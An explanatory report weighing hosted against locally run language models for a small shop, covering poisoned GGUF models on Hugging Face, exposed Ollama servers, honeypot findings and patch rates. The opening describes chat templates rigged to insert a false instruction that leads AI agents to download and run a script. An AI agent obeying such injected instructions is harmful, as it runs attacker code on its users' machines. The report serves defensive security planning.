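The other three models, from an account called timdedid, targeted AI agents. When a message contained a common phrase such as "What is", the template added a false instruction to download and run a script. The attack worked only if the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission to run commands. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

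These attacks changed the template rather than what the model had learned, so they differ from the trained backdoors discussed earlier. They show that criminals have started using a method researchers demonstrated in 2025.

In the Mir2k attack, updating automatically would have been riskier than keeping an early copy. The account uploaded its models with harmless templates on November 22 and 24 and added the command only on November 26, as Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*. A self-updating server that had fetched the model on November 25 would have received the new template at its first restart after the change. A server with a pinned copy from November 25 would have had the hidden program but not the instruction that led users to start it. That copy still isn't safe to keep, because it contains the attacker's program.

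A sealed server would also have blocked the script in the timdedid attack, because the agent could not have downloaded it. But a firewall around the server doesn't protect an employee who copies a command from the model's answer and runs it on a laptop. The shop should treat any command from a model as untrusted.

The scan found only five malicious repositories among 3.27 million, about one in 650,000, but it may have missed other methods of attack, and people don't choose models at random. All five were advertised as "uncensored" or "abliterated", meaning altered to refuse fewer requests. A user who wants such a version usually has to trust someone other than the original maker. The most popular one had 1,488 downloads, more than half of the total, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026).

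### Flaws in the software that runs the model

The shop also needs a program that loads the model and answers requests. Ollama, which builds on software like llama.cpp for running compressed models, is popular on personal computers and small servers. Companies with many users often choose vLLM. Customers of a hosted model leave this work to the provider.

*Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Ollama versions before 0.17.1 have a flaw, CVE-2026-7482, that can expose a server's memory to strangers who can reach the server. That memory may hold prompts or credentials, so running a model locally doesn't guarantee that its data stays private.

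A flaw in llama.cpp seems much less serious. *GGUF Python Reader*, a notice on Hugging Face, reports that the Python tool for reading GGUF files lacks size limits, so a tiny malicious file can make a program that uses the tool hang or run out of memory. The main C++ software has these limits, and the notice describes no way to steal data. The shop could reduce the risk by inspecting unfamiliar files on a separate machine.

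Attackers also look for the servers directly. In late October 2026, the security company Vectoral put 14 decoys online that imitated misconfigured Ollama, vLLM and LiteLLM servers. Lenhard (2026), in *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network*, reports that the first malicious request arrived within five hours. Over four weeks, the decoys received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses. About three-quarters of the requests only gathered information, such as which models were available, and requests for a model to generate output came from about 6% of the addresses. Most of this traffic was therefore searching for targets, but attackers could soon find a server with a serious flaw.

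*When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attacks in which intruders exploited LiteLLM gateways, stole credentials and used the victims' machines to mine cryptocurrency.

### How a private server becomes public

By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, which is why it doesn't ask for a password. Someone can change one setting so that a colleague or another server can use it. If the machine has a public address and nothing else blocks the connection, anyone on the internet can then use the model too.

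Docker can cause the same mistake less obviously. The example command in Ollama's Docker instructions makes the server reachable from outside the machine. Cornelißen warns that ufw, a common Linux firewall tool, doesn't block these outside connections because Docker's traffic bypasses it. An administrator could therefore block the port in ufw and wrongly believe the server is private.

Researchers have counted these servers in several ways, and the totals differ widely. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes repeated scans over 293 days that found 175,108 Ollama hosts in 130 countries. This is a cumulative total, not the number online at any one time. About 23,000 hosts accounted for most of the observations, while 36% of all hosts appeared only once. Because home internet connections often change addresses, the total may also count some machines more than once.

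On November 10, 2026, the security company Rapid7 found 7,675 open Ollama servers. It read their lists of models without sending the models any requests. On 4,209 of them (54.8%), the lists contained signs that strangers had been there, such as models loaded from unfamiliar addresses or names that attackers use to mark a server they have found.

Ransomfeed's *I server Ollama esposti mostrano segni di attività non autorizzate* notes that Rapid7's scan could not establish whether anyone had stolen data. Rapid7 also warned that such statistics should exclude likely decoys. On 55 servers, the names contained file paths that resembled attempts to exploit an old Ollama flaw, but Rapid7 didn't know which versions the servers were running. The 54.8% is good evidence that strangers find and use open servers, but much weaker evidence of serious breaches.

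Broader counts include many products that don't run models. Censys (2026) reported 63% growth in exposed AI infrastructure over nine months. Its July scan of all public IPv4 addresses found 267,915 servers (Hinton, 2026, *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical Flaw*), of which 113,926 ran n8n, a tool for automating office tasks. Mysterium VPN counted 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, only 2% of which had a web login (Paganini, 2026, *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*).

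The security company Intruder searched public records of website certificates for names beginning with "ai" or "llm", among others, and collected just over two million hosts. This helps find servers to examine, but such a name doesn't show that a host runs a model or that strangers can use it.

A server open to strangers can undo the main benefit of running a model locally. They can use the shop's hardware and add models. They could presumably also put a different model under the name that the assistant requests, which would have the same effect as a breach of the hub. If the server can search internal documents, they might be able to retrieve those too.

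Some open servers could also cost their owners money. About 79% of those in Rapid7's scan listed at least one model that runs on Ollama's cloud service, and if the owner had signed in, a stranger might have been able to use the owner's account. Requests to these models go from the local server to Ollama's cloud, so a team that wants to keep its messages in-house should turn off Ollama's cloud features.

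The firewall has to restrict incoming connections as well as outgoing ones, so that only the shop's own program can reach the model server. If it blocks only outgoing connections, the server can still send data in its answers to incoming requests. The shop can check by requesting the server's model list over a phone's mobile data connection. If the list appears, the server is open. If it doesn't, the shop should still check the server's other addresses and ports.

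### Repairing one service or thousands of copies

A lab can fix a hosted model for every customer at once, but the publisher of a downloadable model must rely on users to install a corrected file.

By November 29, Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories that hosted the malicious GGUF models, but one of the files was still available from Ollama's public library, where Hugging Face could not remove it. It was listed as timdedid/qwen3-1.7b-cyber and had 173 downloads. Cornelißen confirmed that its hash matched one of the malicious files in Düzgün's report. Neither company could delete copies that users had already downloaded to their computers.

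It is also hard to find the owners and warn them, because SentinelLABS could not classify the network behind nearly a fifth of the Ollama hosts it observed. Many owners use the same few model families, with Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 consistently the most common, and 48% of hosts had a model in the same compressed format. A flaw in one popular model or format could therefore require thousands of separate repairs.

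There seem to be no good figures on how quickly people replace a faulty model, but software update rates give some idea. Censys tracked servers running Cleo, a file-transfer product. Before a critical flaw became public in October 2024, a median of 1.9% of the servers it saw again upgraded each month. The disclosure raised that rate to 38.4%.

If owners of a faulty model acted at the lower rate, 79% of the copies would still be in use after a year. At the higher rate, 23% would remain after three months:

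share remaining = (1 − monthly upgrade rate)^months

The calculation assumes a constant rate, which is optimistic because some owners never act. Publicity evidently helps a great deal, but it doesn't reach everyone. Censys also tracked the oldest versions of Cleo and three other products for two and a half years, and their share of exposed servers changed by about one percentage point or less.

Fixes for the software around the model also spread slowly. With the sealed setup, the shop is especially likely to miss a little-publicized fix, like the March one for the Transformers flaw, because nothing on the server updates itself. The server's isolation makes many flaws harder to exploit, but the shop still has to install the fixes eventually.

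A provider can quickly fix a fault for all its customers at once, but only after noticing it, which took weeks with Anthropic's 2025 infrastructure bugs. Until then, customers can't return to an older version unless the provider offers one.

A local owner can make recalls work better by keeping a list of every server, with its model's name, commit and hash, and its package versions. Someone at the shop could compare that list with security notices once a week. Hashes are more useful than names because they also identify renamed copies, as the file on Ollama shows. The person checking needs permission to take a server offline for an urgent fix without waiting for the next planned update.

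### The case for each side

The strongest argument for a hosted model is that the lab employs people to protect it. A bicycle shop with two or three developers probably has nobody watching its model server on a Saturday night. OpenAI and Mistral found no evidence that the intruders of 2026 had reached users' data, and there is no known case of an outsider altering a lab's hosted model. Meanwhile, thousands of people have left local servers open to anyone. For most small companies, their own mistakes are more likely than a successful attack on a lab's model.

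That comparison isn't entirely fair to local models. Internet scans miss servers that are properly closed, so they can't show what share of local installations are badly protected. Evidence about the providers' security also comes largely from their own investigations, and customers can't inspect the systems.

The case for running a model locally is strongest when the data would cause lasting harm if it leaked. A provider can't undo the theft of a patient's medical history the way it can repair a faulty model. A clinic that runs the model on a sealed server never gives the provider that history. It can also verify the exact model it uses and keep working if the provider changes its terms or shuts the service down. These benefits hold only if a downloadable model does the job well enough and a named person maintains the server.

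The shop could run its small sorting model on a sealed server, where updates are rare and the hardware is cheap, and keep using the lab's large model to draft replies. Its program could strip personal details from messages to the lab, as it should for a data vendor, and put them back into the reply. The lab would still see the complaint about the missing bicycle, but anyone who stole it from the lab would find it much harder to identify the customer.

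The self-updating setup is the hardest to recommend as it stands, because the shop loses the protection of the lab's security staff without gaining much control over what gets installed. If the shop prefers it for convenience, it should at least pin the model version and wait a few days before installing new packages, except for security fixes.
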